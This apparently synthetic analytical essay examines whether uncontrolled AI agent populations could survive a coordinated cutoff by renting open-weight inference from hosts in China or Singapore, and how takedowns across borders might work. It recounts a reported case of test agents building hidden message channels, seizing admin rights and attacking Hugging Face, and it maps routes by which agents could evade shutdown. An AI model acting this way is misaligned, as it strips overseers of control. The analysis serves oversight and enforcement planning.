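# Jurisdictional arbitrage among inference hosts for open-weight models

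## Hosted open-weight models and the states that can give orders to a host

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set by training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Most customers of a large open-weight model buy inference from an inference host, a company that runs models on its own or rented chips and sells the output over the internet. A developer that sells access to its own model, as DeepSeek does, is a first-party host.

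Because the parameters are public, hosts in many countries sell the same model, and a customer refused by one host can try another. This allows jurisdictional arbitrage, which means getting a service from a country whose authorities will not or cannot stop it, because one's own authorities would. Suppose American and European hosts agreed to refuse a population of AI agents that nobody controlled. Whether the agents could keep running by buying from hosts in Beijing or Singapore would depend a good deal on which states can give a host binding orders.

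### How an agent rents a model

An AI agent is a program that sends a model a description of its task, carries out the action the model proposes, reports the result and repeats. To use a hosted model, the agent or the person running it opens an account with the host, buys credit and receives a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account. Every request includes the key, the name of a model and a text. The host's machines return more text, and the host charges a small amount for each round, priced by the token (a word or part of a word).

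Z.ai, a Chinese developer, hosts its own GLM models. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), customers may have to prepay for the service, and Z.ai may suspend it when their use runs the balance too low. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, GLM-5.2 cost about $1.40 per million tokens sent and $4.40 per million returned in June 2026. At those prices, an agent that sends 50,000 tokens of notes and gets 2,000 back would pay about eight cents, so $100 of credit would last for about 1,270 rounds.

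The licence on GLM-5.2 lets anyone download and run the model without paying Z.ai. But the model has around 744 billion parameters, which take up about 744 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and Tom's Hardware says running it requires a cluster of data-centre chips or a high-memory workstation. An agent that can copy the model for free may therefore still need a host to run it.

A host cuts off a customer by closing the account, rejecting its keys, and turning away new accounts that look like the old one. Z.ai reserves all of these powers in its *Terms of Use*. It may delete an account if the registration details are false, or if the customer's e-mail address or phone number stops working and the customer doesn't replace it within three business days. If the same customer returns under another name, Z.ai may delete the new account too. Knowing which accounts to close is harder. In the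 data-processing terms attached to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Z.ai promises not to store what business customers send or receive through its programming interface. An investigator who arrived a week late would find account and payment records but, if Z.ai keeps to the policy, no conversations.

A government can make a closed model unavailable everywhere with an order to one company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not keep them running for Americans alone, Tom's Hardware reported, so it temporarily switched both off worldwide. No order to a single company could do that to a model whose parameters are already on other companies' machines. Knowledge Atlas Technology, Z.ai's Beijing parent, reported in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*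 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had all integrated its GLM-5 model within 24 hours of release. Changing hosts can also take the customer very little work. The sample settings in Nous Research's *Provider Routing*, a manual page for agent software, use the Chinese developer Moonshot as the first host for one of its Kimi models and the American company Together as the backup if Moonshot fails.

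Many customers leave even that choice to a router, a service that takes a customer's request and payment and passes the request to one of many hosts. OpenRouter, an American router, offers more than 400 models from over 60 hosts through one address and one key. By default it moves any host with a serious outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue, then chooses among the cheapest of the rest with odds that fall with the square of the price. Take three healthy hosts charging $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, which makes them the first choice for about 73, 18 and 8 per cent of requests. If the $1 host drops out, the other two divide the traffic roughly 69 to 31, and the customer has changed nothing. (Requests that include tools, as agents' requests commonly do, go through a ranking by quality first, and price counts only within each tier.)

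OpenRouter notes in its guide to reliability that if every host of a model fails at once, a customer can't switch hosts and needs to have named a different model as a reserve. A coordinated cutoff is an agreement among hosts to refuse service to an identified agent population at the same time, so that those agents have no host left to switch to. Displacement is the share of the blocked activity that continues with another supplier.

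A state could also apply a cutoff at the router. A customer whose only account is with one router can lose access to sixty hosts at once. In August 2025, a database fault took all of OpenRouter down for about 50 minutes, including its fallbacks. A customer who is cut off could still open accounts directly with the hosts or try a router in another country, such as ZenMux, which is run by the Singapore company AI Force.

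### Agents with no one in charge

An agent population is a large number of running copies of AI agents. In the hypothetical case considered here, no person or company controls them. The agents are built on an open-weight model, hold accounts with several hosts, and pay with money they have earned or stolen. Whoever started them has lost the passwords, died, or never meant to start them, so the police have no operator to go to. The model's developer can't shut the agents down because they run on other companies' machines. Only the hosts can do that.

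People ask about this because agents have already acted outside their developer's control. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reports that from May 2026, agents in separate test environments at OpenAI found ways to leave messages for one another, apparently after researchers had failed to give one model a file it needed. Some agents gained administrator rights on company systems and made a change that caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI revoked the rights and removed the message channel. Within days, the agents had built another channel, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

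Those agents ran on OpenAI's own systems, not on rented open weights. OpenAI controlled the machines, the accounts and the models, so it never had to ask a foreign company for help, even though its first repair failed. The episode is evidence that agents can coordinate and get out of a test environment, but not that they can rent computing abroad and keep paying for it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in response, fits the OpenAI case better than the hypothetical one because it would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and nobody has that ability over published weights. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, counts this as an advantage for governments, because a supplier cannot take back a model that a ministry already holds, though the supplier cannot take it back from anyone else either.

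A host that is willing to monitor or restrict inference has the means to do so. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting inference, and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. However, the ratings are based on the products of four vendors, and Ansari states that they hold only where the company running the model cooperates. Open-weight models running outside the big commercial providers are a gap in the coverage. What can compel an uncooperative host depends on the law and on where the host keeps its property.

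### Where a state's orders stop

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules about conduct from its power to enforce them. The classic statement of this distinction is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. In 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France protested that Turkey had no jurisdiction over a Frenchman's conduct on a French ship on the high seas.

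The Permanent Court of International Justice found for Turkey on the casting vote of the court's president. It held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to people and acts abroad, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory unless some rule, such as a treaty, permits it. Later treaties reversed the outcome for collisions at sea, and many lawyers now think the court gave states too much freedom to apply their laws abroad and expect a real connection between the state and the conduct. The limit on enforcement still stands. Turkey could try the officer because his ship had come into port, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him.

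The US Congress could make it a crime for a company in Beijing to sell inference to a listed agent population, but American marshals could not enter the Beijing data centre and shut it down. They would have to wait until some of the company's property came within US jurisdiction.

### Six holds on a host

A host can have property or dealings in several countries at once, and each gives some state a hold on it.

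The state where a host is registered can fine the company, prosecute its directors or remove it from the company register. A host can easily change which state has these powers, because registering elsewhere takes only paperwork. Tencent, for example, sells its WorkBuddy service through a Korean company to customers in South Korea and through a Singapore company to the rest of the world.

A parent company's home state can influence a subsidiary indirectly, by ordering the parent to instruct it. The subsidiary usually has reason to comply, because the parent tends to control the engineers, the budget and the next version of the model.

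The state where the servers are located has the most direct control over a host, because its police can seize the machines and its regulators can have them disconnected. The servers need not be in the parent company's home country. Citing the company's prospectus, ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, rents computing from suppliers in both China and Singapore.

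The chip supplier's state can block further sales and support. It usually cannot switch off chips the host has already installed, so this power takes effect over years and is of little use against agents that are buying tokens now.

A state can freeze a host's money through the host's bank. The United States has the widest reach because so much trade is conducted in dollars. Its blocking sanctions freeze a party's assets and bar US persons from almost all dealings with that party. Its secondary sanctions penalise foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party.

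Last, the state where the customers are can forbid them to buy, or order its own banks and networks to block the seller. When the customers are a population of agents, the state that matters is the one where the server sending their requests is located.

Work on compute sovereignty (a state's control over the computing it depends on) sorts part of this list into three levels: whether the data centres are on the state's territory, whether a domestic company runs them, and whether a domestic company makes the chips. A state can have strong control at one level and little at another. Singapore has data centres, but foreign companies run many of them, and it makes none of the leading AI chips.

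The ties that let a state give orders to a host can be spread across several jurisdictions, as they are for Z.ai. Its parent is a joint-stock company established in China and listed in Hong Kong. The parent traded as Knowledge Atlas Technology until July 2026, when its English name became Z.AI Co., Ltd., according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026). Foreign customers who sign up at Z.ai contract with a different company, in Singapore.

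| Hold | In Z.ai's case | State with the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The seller is Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd.; Singapore law and arbitration govern the contract (*Terms of Use*) | Singapore |
| Parent company | Z.AI Co., Ltd., of Beijing | China |
| Servers | "Generally" in Singapore (*Privacy Policy*), perhaps also in China | Singapore, perhaps China |
| Chip supplier | Huawei for training, by Z.ai's own account (Tom's Hardware) | China |
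| Bank | Dollar prices, so some payments probably touch American banks or card networks | United States, in part |
| Customers | In 218 countries and regions, by the parent's count (Knowledge Atlas Technology); some buy through OpenRouter | Each customer's own state; the United States over OpenRouter |

The location of the servers is uncertain. The Singapore seller commits only to "generally" providing the service from Singapore, and it may pass data to affiliates elsewhere. The parent told investors about "token exports" that use China's energy, chips and data centres, and about looking for computing partners overseas. A customer cannot tell which data centre handled a given request, and a Singapore official with a court order might find that the machines are in another country.

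American officials have the weakest position in this table, but they do have some power. They could order OpenRouter to drop Z.ai or close particular accounts, though the customers could then go directly to the Singapore seller. American rules also influence Z.ai's contracts, which require customers to confirm that they are not in Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or on various sanctions lists. One of these is the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that may not receive goods and technology without a licence. Z.ai's own parent has been on it since January 2025. Customers can easily give such a confirmation, so it is weak evidence of what Z.ai would do if the US government asked it to cut someone off.

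### Who picks the country

An agent's requests can reach a foreign host by design or through routine routing. An operator, or an agent acting by itself, may look for a lenient country because hosts at home have refused it. Criminals have long done this with bulletproof hosting, in which companies rent out servers and knowingly ignore complaints about their customers. A router may also send requests abroad without anyone trying to escape the law, because the foreign host was cheaper at that moment or the domestic one had an outage. The router's management can prevent this by removing the host from its list, and OpenRouter also lets customers exclude a host or name the only ones they will accept.

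A host can also choose where it is legally based. The company that sells Z.ai's services and the one through which Tencent sells WorkBuddy have addresses in the same Singapore office tower. Tax, investors, or foreign customers' unease about Chinese contracts could each explain the choice of Singapore, and the companies may never have considered a cutoff of AI agents. The choice still determines which country's courts can give the seller orders.

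For arbitrage to defeat a coordinated cutoff, three conditions have to hold together:

1. A host outside the agreement has the model, along with enough chips to serve it.
2. Neither that host nor any government with a sufficient hold on it will act against the agents.
3. The agents can reach the host over the network and can pay it in a form that it accepts.

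## Where the hosts are registered and how much traffic they carry

OpenRouter's *Providers* (2026) is a directory of the hosts it sends requests to. It lists the country of each host's headquarters and the number of tokens the host handled over the last day and the last month, so anyone can add up the traffic by country. In a copy from 17 September 2026, 87 hosts had handled about 489 trillion tokens over the previous month.

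Each country's share below is the total monthly tokens of the hosts headquartered there, divided by 489 trillion. The last column applies the same method to a copy of OpenRouter's host list from 1 May, which had 73 hosts with about 118 trillion tokens in total.

| Headquarters | Hosts, September | Tokens a month, September | Share, September | Share, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46 | 251.1 trillion | 51% | 61% |
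| China | 6 | 131.7 trillion | 27% | 7% |
| Singapore | 6 | 40.6 trillion | 8% | 25% |
| Europe (France, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden) | 4 | 3.0 trillion | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Indonesia and Israel | 2 | 0.1 trillion | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No country given | 23 | 62.7 trillion | 13% | 6% |

All six Singapore hosts (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, SiliconFlow, Moonshot and ByteDance's Seed) have Chinese parents. Together with the six hosts in China, they handled 172 trillion tokens in September, or 35 per cent of the total, up from 32 per cent in May. The large shift from Singapore to China therefore took place mostly among Chinese companies. SiliconFlow's traffic fell from 16.7 trillion tokens a month to 4.3 trillion, while Tencent, which OpenRouter did not list in May, handled 62.7 trillion. Daily shares vary even more than monthly ones. On the latest day in the May copy, China's share was about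 14 per cent, double its monthly figure, because Xiaomi's traffic had just jumped.

European hosts carry so little traffic that a cutoff by Western hosts would be almost entirely an American decision. By late November the Dutch host Nebius had grown to 1.7 per cent of traffic, according to Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a tracker of each host's estimated daily tokens and income.

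Vantage's figures also allow a partial recount for 27 November. DeepSeek had 16.7 per cent of that day's tokens, Tencent 12.5, Baidu 1.7 and StreamLake 0.6, so hosts in China had at least 31.5 per cent. MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud, in Singapore, had another 3.2 per cent. Hosts with Chinese parents therefore had about 35 per cent, not counting Xiaomi, Z.ai and smaller hosts, but Tencent's share had been 34 points higher a week earlier.

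The September copy is safer to use. Vantage's counts for DeepSeek and Z.ai on 16 September match OpenRouter's almost exactly, but its shares for the week to 22 November imply a total of roughly 300 trillion tokens. The Chinese business news service Yicai Global reported 210 trillion for the same week in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

The 23 hosts without a country make both counts incomplete. The largest, with 27.4 trillion tokens, is "Stealth", a label for models that their developers are testing anonymously. The group also includes StepFun, a Shanghai developer, with 1.4 trillion. If all 23 were Chinese, the Chinese-owned share in September would be 48 per cent instead of 35.

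### Taking out the closed models

Much of the American total is irrelevant to agents that run on an open-weight model. OpenAI handled 63 trillion tokens in the September copy, presumably nearly all for closed models, whose parameters the developer does not release. Agents built on GLM or DeepSeek could not run on OpenAI's servers anyway, so OpenAI's refusal would not affect them.

A rough correction is to drop the eight American entries that sell mostly closed models or a large volume of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Anthropic's Claude service on Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Bedrock and two Google services. They account for 122 trillion tokens. Of the remaining 367 trillion, American hosts carry 35 per cent, hosts in China 36 per cent and hosts in Singapore 11 per cent. The Chinese-owned share rises from 35 per cent to 47 per cent.

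This correction wrongly removes the tokens from open-weight models hosted by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and wrongly keeps any tokens from the larger Qwen models that Alibaba Cloud has kept closed. Dropping the eight entries removes 25 per cent of tokens. By comparison, the venture investor Tunguz found that closed models produced 30.9 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified in June 2026. For agents that run on open-weight models, "nearly half" is therefore a fairer description of the Chinese-owned share than "about a third".

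### The address, the seller and the servers

A court cannot identify which company to send an order to from a host's headquarters country alone. *AI provider information* (2026), published by LLM Gateway, another router, lists the company that LLM Gateway contracts with for each host it resells. It gives China as the home country of every host in this table that LLM Gateway resells.

| Host | Country in OpenRouter's directory | Company that sells to LLM Gateway |
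|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. |
| Tencent Cloud | China | Tencent Cloud LLC |
| Xiaomi | China | Xiaomi Technologies Singapore Pte. Ltd. |
| Alibaba Cloud | Singapore | Alibaba Cloud US LLC |
| Z.ai | Singapore | Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd. |
| MiniMax | Singapore | Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. |
| Moonshot | Singapore | Novascent Private Limited |
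| SiliconFlow | Singapore | Not in LLM Gateway's catalogue |

DeepSeek is the simplest case because its directory entry lists it in China, and its seller and parent company are both there. An American or Singaporean court that wanted to stop DeepSeek from serving an account would have no local seller to which it could issue an order.

Alibaba Cloud is spread much more widely. OpenRouter lists it in Singapore, its parent is Chinese, and LLM Gateway buys from an American company in the group. Alibaba Cloud processes requests in Singapore unless the customer picks Frankfurt, Virginia or Beijing. A customer could sign with the American company, have its requests answered in Germany, and depend on engineers who report to management in Hangzhou. OpenRouter's data format allows for this spread by recording headquarters and data centres in separate fields. The sample entry for OpenAI in *List all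 providers*, a page of OpenRouter's programmer documentation, has an American headquarters and data centres in the United States and Ireland.

LLM Gateway warns that some hosts sell through different affiliates depending on the customer's location, and that its catalogue names the affiliate assigned to LLM Gateway's own billing address. Agents that gave a billing address in Jakarta might therefore never deal with Alibaba's American company, in which case an order against that company would not affect them.

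Counting tokens by the company that sells them, rather than by its parent, greatly changes each country's share. If OpenRouter buys from the same companies as LLM Gateway, Tencent's and Alibaba's tokens count as American by seller, and Xiaomi's as Singaporean. American companies would then have sold 66 per cent of the September tokens, Singaporean companies 13 per cent and Chinese companies 8 per cent, compared with a Chinese share of 35 per cent by parent.

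The 8 per cent figure probably overstates the reach of American and Singaporean courts. A seller in Singapore may be little more than a name on the contract and a bank account, and the parent could move its customers to another subsidiary. But the seller collects the money and can close a customer's account, so a court order against it would at least force the parent to do something about that customer.

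### One model and its sixteen hosts

Country totals don't show whether a particular model would still be for sale after a cutoff. GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model whose price and size came up earlier, is a good test because so many companies took it up. In June 2026 the Italian site AI-Radar named sixteen hosts that offered it through OpenRouter. Sorted by the countries in OpenRouter's directory, they are:

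- United States (12): Wafer, NovitaAI, Together, Cloudflare, Fireworks, Friendli, Parasail, AtlasCloud, io.net, DeepInfra, Morph and Phala.
- Singapore (2): Z.ai and SiliconFlow.
- China (1): StreamLake, the cloud business of the video company Kuaishou.
- No country given (1): Ambient.

If every American host refused, three hosts would remain, or four if Ambient is outside the United States. None of the sixteen hosts is European, so adding European hosts to the refusal would not change that number.

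An agent could still operate after losing twelve of the sixteen hosts, because it needs only one that will accept its money. The remaining hosts would not necessarily charge more. According to Vantage, on 27 November StreamLake charged $0.28 per million tokens sent to GLM-5.2 and $0.88 per million returned, exactly a fifth of what Z.ai charged in October. The agent's round that costs eight cents at Z.ai would cost about 1.6 cents at StreamLake.

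Capacity might be a tighter limit. StreamLake handled about 44 billion GLM-5.2 tokens on 27 November, equivalent to some 840,000 of those rounds. Its total across all models was 207 billion that day, down from 823 billion on 4 September. Z.ai fell from 1.52 trillion on 31 August to 153 billion on 11 October, and SiliconFlow from 626 billion on the latest day in the May copy to 119 billion on the latest day in the September one. Each may have since given its idle machines other work, and many of the tokens on the busy days may have needed little computing. Still, all three have served several times their most recent load, and a modest agent population would fit within the difference.

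Z.ai could not cut off the supply by itself, because Chinese hosts sell one another's models. On 27 November, StreamLake's busiest model was one of DeepSeek's. Alibaba Cloud's busiest model was also one of DeepSeek's, and Alibaba Cloud sold more tokens of it than of any of its own Qwen models. It also offered one of Moonshot's Kimi models. To take a popular Chinese model off the market in China and Singapore, the authorities would have to deal with the developer and several of its competitors.

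### Where a model was made and where it runs

News reports often compare Chinese and American AI by which models people use, and by that measure China is far ahead on OpenRouter. Yicai Global reported that in the week to 22 November 2026, six of the nine most used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones handled 19 trillion. All models together handled 210 trillion tokens that week, so Chinese models had at least 53 per cent of the total. These figures don't show which countries' models handled the remaining 80 trillion or so.

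The share of traffic that went to China may have been less than half. Two DeepSeek models led the ranking, with 65 trillion and 15.4 trillion tokens. Over the same seven days, DeepSeek's own servers handled about 12.7 trillion OpenRouter tokens across all models, by Vantage's daily counts, so they ran at most 16 per cent of the two models' use. Adding everything that StreamLake and Alibaba Cloud handled that week, whatever the model, raises the maximum to 24 per cent. Other hosts ran at least three quarters. American companies such as DeepInfra probably handled much of that, though SiliconFlow, Tencent and Baidu may have handled some.

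These proportions can change within days. In the week to 22 November, all hosts together averaged 9.3 trillion tokens a day for DeepSeek's leading model. By 27 November, DeepSeek alone was running 6.1 trillion a day. If total demand held steady, its share of the model's traffic had risen from less than a fifth to about two thirds.

The customers, too, are mostly outside China. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. They worked from records of each request, such as the time, the model, the host and the number of tokens, and had no access to the text. They placed each customer by the billing location on the account, which can mislead when a company pays for staff in several countries. Chinese open-weight models began at about 1 per cent of weekly traffic in late 2024, reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks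 of 2025 and averaged 13 per cent over the year. (The study counts a model as Chinese if its developer is in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong.)

Liao points out in *China's Token Exports Are Exploding* that customers with a billing address in China bought only 6 per cent of the tokens in that study. Customers in the United States bought 47 per cent, those in Europe 21 per cent and those in Singapore 9 per cent. Liao puts Chinese open-weight models' share of the tokens at about 20 per cent in the later months. Even if customers in China used only those models, customers elsewhere would account for at least 14 of those 20 percentage points.

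Liao argues that American clouds probably serve most of this foreign demand. Amazon Bedrock offered DeepSeek's R1 model from data centres in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, and by February 2026 it had added models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba. Microsoft and Google also sell DeepSeek models as managed services. Companies like this arrangement because one American supplier handles the billing, security and legal responsibility.

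The evidence supports a weaker claim than Liao's. A billing address identifies who paid, but a customer in Texas can send requests to Hangzhou. The catalogues of Amazon, Microsoft and Google show that American companies could serve most foreign demand for Chinese models, and DeepSeek's figures for mid-November are consistent with other hosts having carried much of the traffic. The figures for 27 November show how quickly a developer can win that traffic back.

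The effect of a coordinated cutoff depends more on where a model runs than on where it was made. American authorities can reach an American host as easily when it serves a Chinese model as when it serves an American one. A cutoff could therefore remove much of the capacity for serving Chinese models without the Chinese government's help, though it would not affect the hosts in China and Singapore.

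### Free offers and repeated text

Free offers inflate some hosts' shares. Sinolytics, a consultancy that follows China, attributes a jump of about 150 per cent in OpenRouter's weekly tokens to free access to two models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Once Tencent began to charge for Hy3, DeepSeek's V4 Flash was cheaper, and the blogger minimaxir (2026) wondered whether Hy3 had kept its lead because of customers it gained while it was free. On 26 August, entries to which Vantage attributes no income, chiefly Stealth and Nvidia, handled about 5.2 trillion of the day's 18.4 trillion tokens.

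Tencent's size in the September copy may therefore be partly due to an offer that had already ended. Without Tencent, the share of hosts in China that month falls from 27 per cent to 16. An agent population would have its own reasons to look for free access, but it could not rely on free offers because a host can withdraw them overnight.

Tokens are also a poor measure of computing work. OpenRouter counts both the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model returns. As minimaxir explains, a model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent has to resend the whole conversation at every step. Hosts save time by storing the results of processing text they have already seen. Vantage estimates that for DeepSeek's leading model on 27 November, about 972,000 of every million tokens were repeated text of this kind, 14,000 were new text from the customer and 14,000 were the model's output.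 A host whose customers run long agent sessions can therefore have a huge token count with fairly modest hardware.

### Traffic that never reaches the router

OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's inference. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's totals leave out sales through developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, models that companies run for themselves and consumer apps. In the spring of 2026, OpenRouter processed about 3 trillion tokens a day while China as a whole used about 140 trillion, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. By late November OpenRouter had grown to about 30 trillion a day, still well short of China's figure for the spring.

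The missing traffic probably makes Chinese hosts look smaller than they are. In the September copy, hosts in China handled about 4.4 trillion tokens a day through OpenRouter, around 3 per cent of what the country was using in the spring. Much of the other 97 per cent must have gone to Chinese companies' own apps and to domestic customers, and foreign accounts might not be able to buy any of that capacity. If hosts opened a few per cent of it to foreign accounts, that would equal everything they sold through OpenRouter in September.

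## Takedown requests across borders

Suppose the FBI has linked an account at a Singapore host to a population of agents that nobody controls. The FBI wants the host to close the account but has no power to order this in Singapore. It can ask the host directly, or ask a company that the host depends on. It can also go through the Singapore authorities, by contacting the police or by formally requesting mutual legal assistance, in which one state uses its legal powers on another's behalf. A private company that the agents had hacked could use only the first two routes.

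| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse report to the host | The host's staff | Hours to days | Closure of the account |
| Request to the host's network supplier or domain registrar | The supplier's staff | About a day for a typical phishing domain; no figures for network suppliers | Disconnection of the whole host |
| Police contact point | Police or prosecutors abroad | Someone answers at any hour; the rest depends on local law | Preserved records, advice, help in finding a suspect |
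| Mutual legal assistance | A ministry abroad, then usually a prosecutor and a court | Up to about three months | Records and other evidence, sometimes seized machines |

The times come from takedowns of criminal websites, the closest precedent with any measurements.

### Asking the host

Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people who deal with criminal websites at takedown firms, targeted companies, service providers and British police forces for *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*. Most takedowns begin with an abuse report, which tells a company that one of its customers is breaking the law or the company's own rules. The host may refuse this request, but criminal behaviour usually breaks its terms of service, which gives it grounds to act.

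Those grounds should be easy to find for an agent. For instance, Z.ai's rule against false registration details would apply, because an agent with no person behind it has no true details to give. Whoever reports the account would not have to prove a crime.

Anyone can open a fake bank page and look up which company hosts it, but outsiders can't see the inference account an agent uses. Investigators who found the server the agent runs on might see only encrypted traffic to a router. To identify the account, they would need its key, a payment reference, or the exact time and origin of a request, which they could get from a copy of the agent's settings or from the router's records.

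The host also has to decide whether to believe the report. Hutchings and colleagues found that this is the main worry of companies that receive such requests, since people sometimes use false reports to take down a competitor. One British officer said that domain registrars ask for a court order in about 80 per cent of police requests. A service provider said that it accepts orders only from courts in the jurisdiction where the website is hosted. If the Singapore host had the same policy, the FBI would need an order from a Singapore court.

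Private firms have much more practice at takedowns than the police do. The people interviewed had taken part in about 1.3 million takedowns, of which the police accounted for 3,022 and specialist firms for about a million. Organisations count takedowns differently, so the paper warns against comparing the totals closely. The firms learn what each provider wants. One prefers an encrypted list of addresses, while another expects a phone call in Mandarin.

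### How removal time depends on who asks

The computer scientists Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton measured how long criminal websites stay online after someone notices them. Much of their work concerned phishing sites, fake pages that trick people into giving away passwords. In their 2007 study, *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, they concluded that removal helps but is too slow to prevent all the harm.

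In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) compared several kinds of site. For phishing, they combined lists of addresses from many sources and monitored each site until the fake page disappeared. For child sexual abuse images, they used logs from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline whose system checked every reported site daily.

| Sites | Who asked for removal | Did they contact hosts abroad? | Number | Mean hours online | Median hours online |
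|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages on free web space, known to the company they imitated | That company or its contractor | Yes | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing pages of the same kind, unknown to that company | Nobody for the company | No | 155 | 114.7 | 29 |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | Yes | 696 | 222.2 | 24.5 |
| Sites recruiting people to launder money | Volunteers, as a low priority | Yes | 67 | 308.2 | 188 |
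| Child sexual abuse images | The IWF | No | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Illegal pharmacies | Apparently nobody | No | 82 | 1,370.7 | 1,404.5 |

A median of zero means that most of those pages were gone before the researchers could visit them. The first two rows cover attacks on two brands of one company in January 2008. The same difference appeared for phishing pages on hijacked computers, where the 105 pages the company knew about lasted 3.5 hours on average and the 88 it had missed lasted more than 100 hours.

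The figures for child sexual abuse images are the most relevant to a foreign inference host. The images were illegal in almost every country, whereas no law anywhere set out what a phishing notice had to contain or what happened to a host that ignored one. Yet the image sites lasted over 150 times as long on average as the phishing pages the company knew about. When a site was in Britain, the IWF wrote to the host, which reportedly removed it within 48 hours. When a site was abroad, the IWF only told the police there, and perhaps a partner hotline. It told the researchers that it was not permitted to send takedown notices outside the UK, whereas the banks' contractors wrote to hosts everywhere.

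The comparison is observational, so other differences may explain some of the gap. Moore and Clayton did not know how the image sites were hosted, and police sometimes leave a site up while they collect evidence. But Moore and Clayton could compare the pharmacies with phishing sites that were hosted in roughly the same way. Both used "fast flux", in which a site's address moves among hijacked computers every few minutes. The phishing sites lasted 96 hours on average, a fourteenth as long as the pharmacies, because banks were trying to remove them.

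Even a motivated requester can act only on what it knows. *The consequence of non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008), a separate study of six months of phishing reports, found that takedown firms were unaware of huge numbers of sites that others had already identified. According to CircleID (2008), a site lasted about five days longer if the responsible firm never learned of it, and two days longer on average if the firm learned late. Moore said in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* that the firms had refused to share their lists.

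A bank loses money to each fake page, so it keeps asking hosts to remove them. The recruitment sites harmed many banks at once, and no bank made removing them a priority. If agents did a little damage to many people, there might likewise be no one pressing for their removal, and each host would be earning money from their accounts. A company under attack from the agents would have reason to press hosts as hard as the banks did, but it would need those hosts to share what they knew about the accounts. Closing an account may not stop an agent for long, since the agent could try to register again. Criminals broke back into about 22 per cent of the hijacked computers within 24 weeks.

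### Asking the host's suppliers

An inference host usually buys its connection from a network company and its domain name from a registrar. Either can cut off access to the host, at least for a while. But neither can tell one customer's encrypted requests from another's, so it would have to cut off all of the host's customers or none. A network company would be reluctant to disconnect a large client over one suspicious account.

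Moore and Clayton considered a similar case, internet providers whose customers' infected computers send spam. Complainants could only threaten to block the provider's traffic or embarrass it publicly, and no one had published figures for how long the computers stayed online. Figures do exist for fast-flux phishing sites, which disappeared only when a registrar suspended the domain name. Half of these sites lasted longer than 25.5 hours. Registrars were slow partly because the names were meaningless and so didn't suggest fraud.

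A 2013 agreement with ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, requires registrars to review well-founded reports from police and similar bodies within 24 hours if the reports come from a jurisdiction where the registrar has an office. The registrar does not have to suspend the name. The agreement covers general endings such as .com, but not Z.ai's address, which uses Anguilla's country ending.

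A court can bypass the registrar and go to the company that runs a domain ending such as .com. In June 2026 the US Justice and Homeland Security departments seized two .com names used for sexual deepfakes. Italian police had alerted them to the site, and they passed evidence to the French authorities, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). An American company, Verisign, runs .com, so a seizure can work even if the servers are abroad. Seizing an inference host's domain would interrupt service for thousands of legitimate customers, and the host could give them a new address the same day.

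### Asking the authorities

Under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, each member state keeps a contact point that other members can reach day and night. The officer on duty can give technical advice, help locate a suspect and arrange for a company to preserve records before it deletes them. The requesting state normally has to make a formal request before it can see most of the preserved records.

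That request goes to a central authority, usually a ministry, which checks it and passes it to a prosecutor or the police. British officers told Hutchings and colleagues that they first ask for the evidence to be preserved, and the local police then obtain a warrant and seize the machine. The process can take three months, so the officers use it only for cases with serious damage or high intelligence value. Another participant said that local police generally do not prioritize foreign requests.

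At Z.ai's June prices, an agent that made one request a minute, sending 50,000 tokens and receiving 2,000 each time, would make about 130,000 requests in three months and pay about $10,000. It could also have changed hosts several times in that period. A warrant for the machine would also be poorly suited, since the same chips serve many other customers. Account and payment records would be the useful evidence because they could lead investigators to accounts elsewhere.

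### Treaties and laws for collecting evidence

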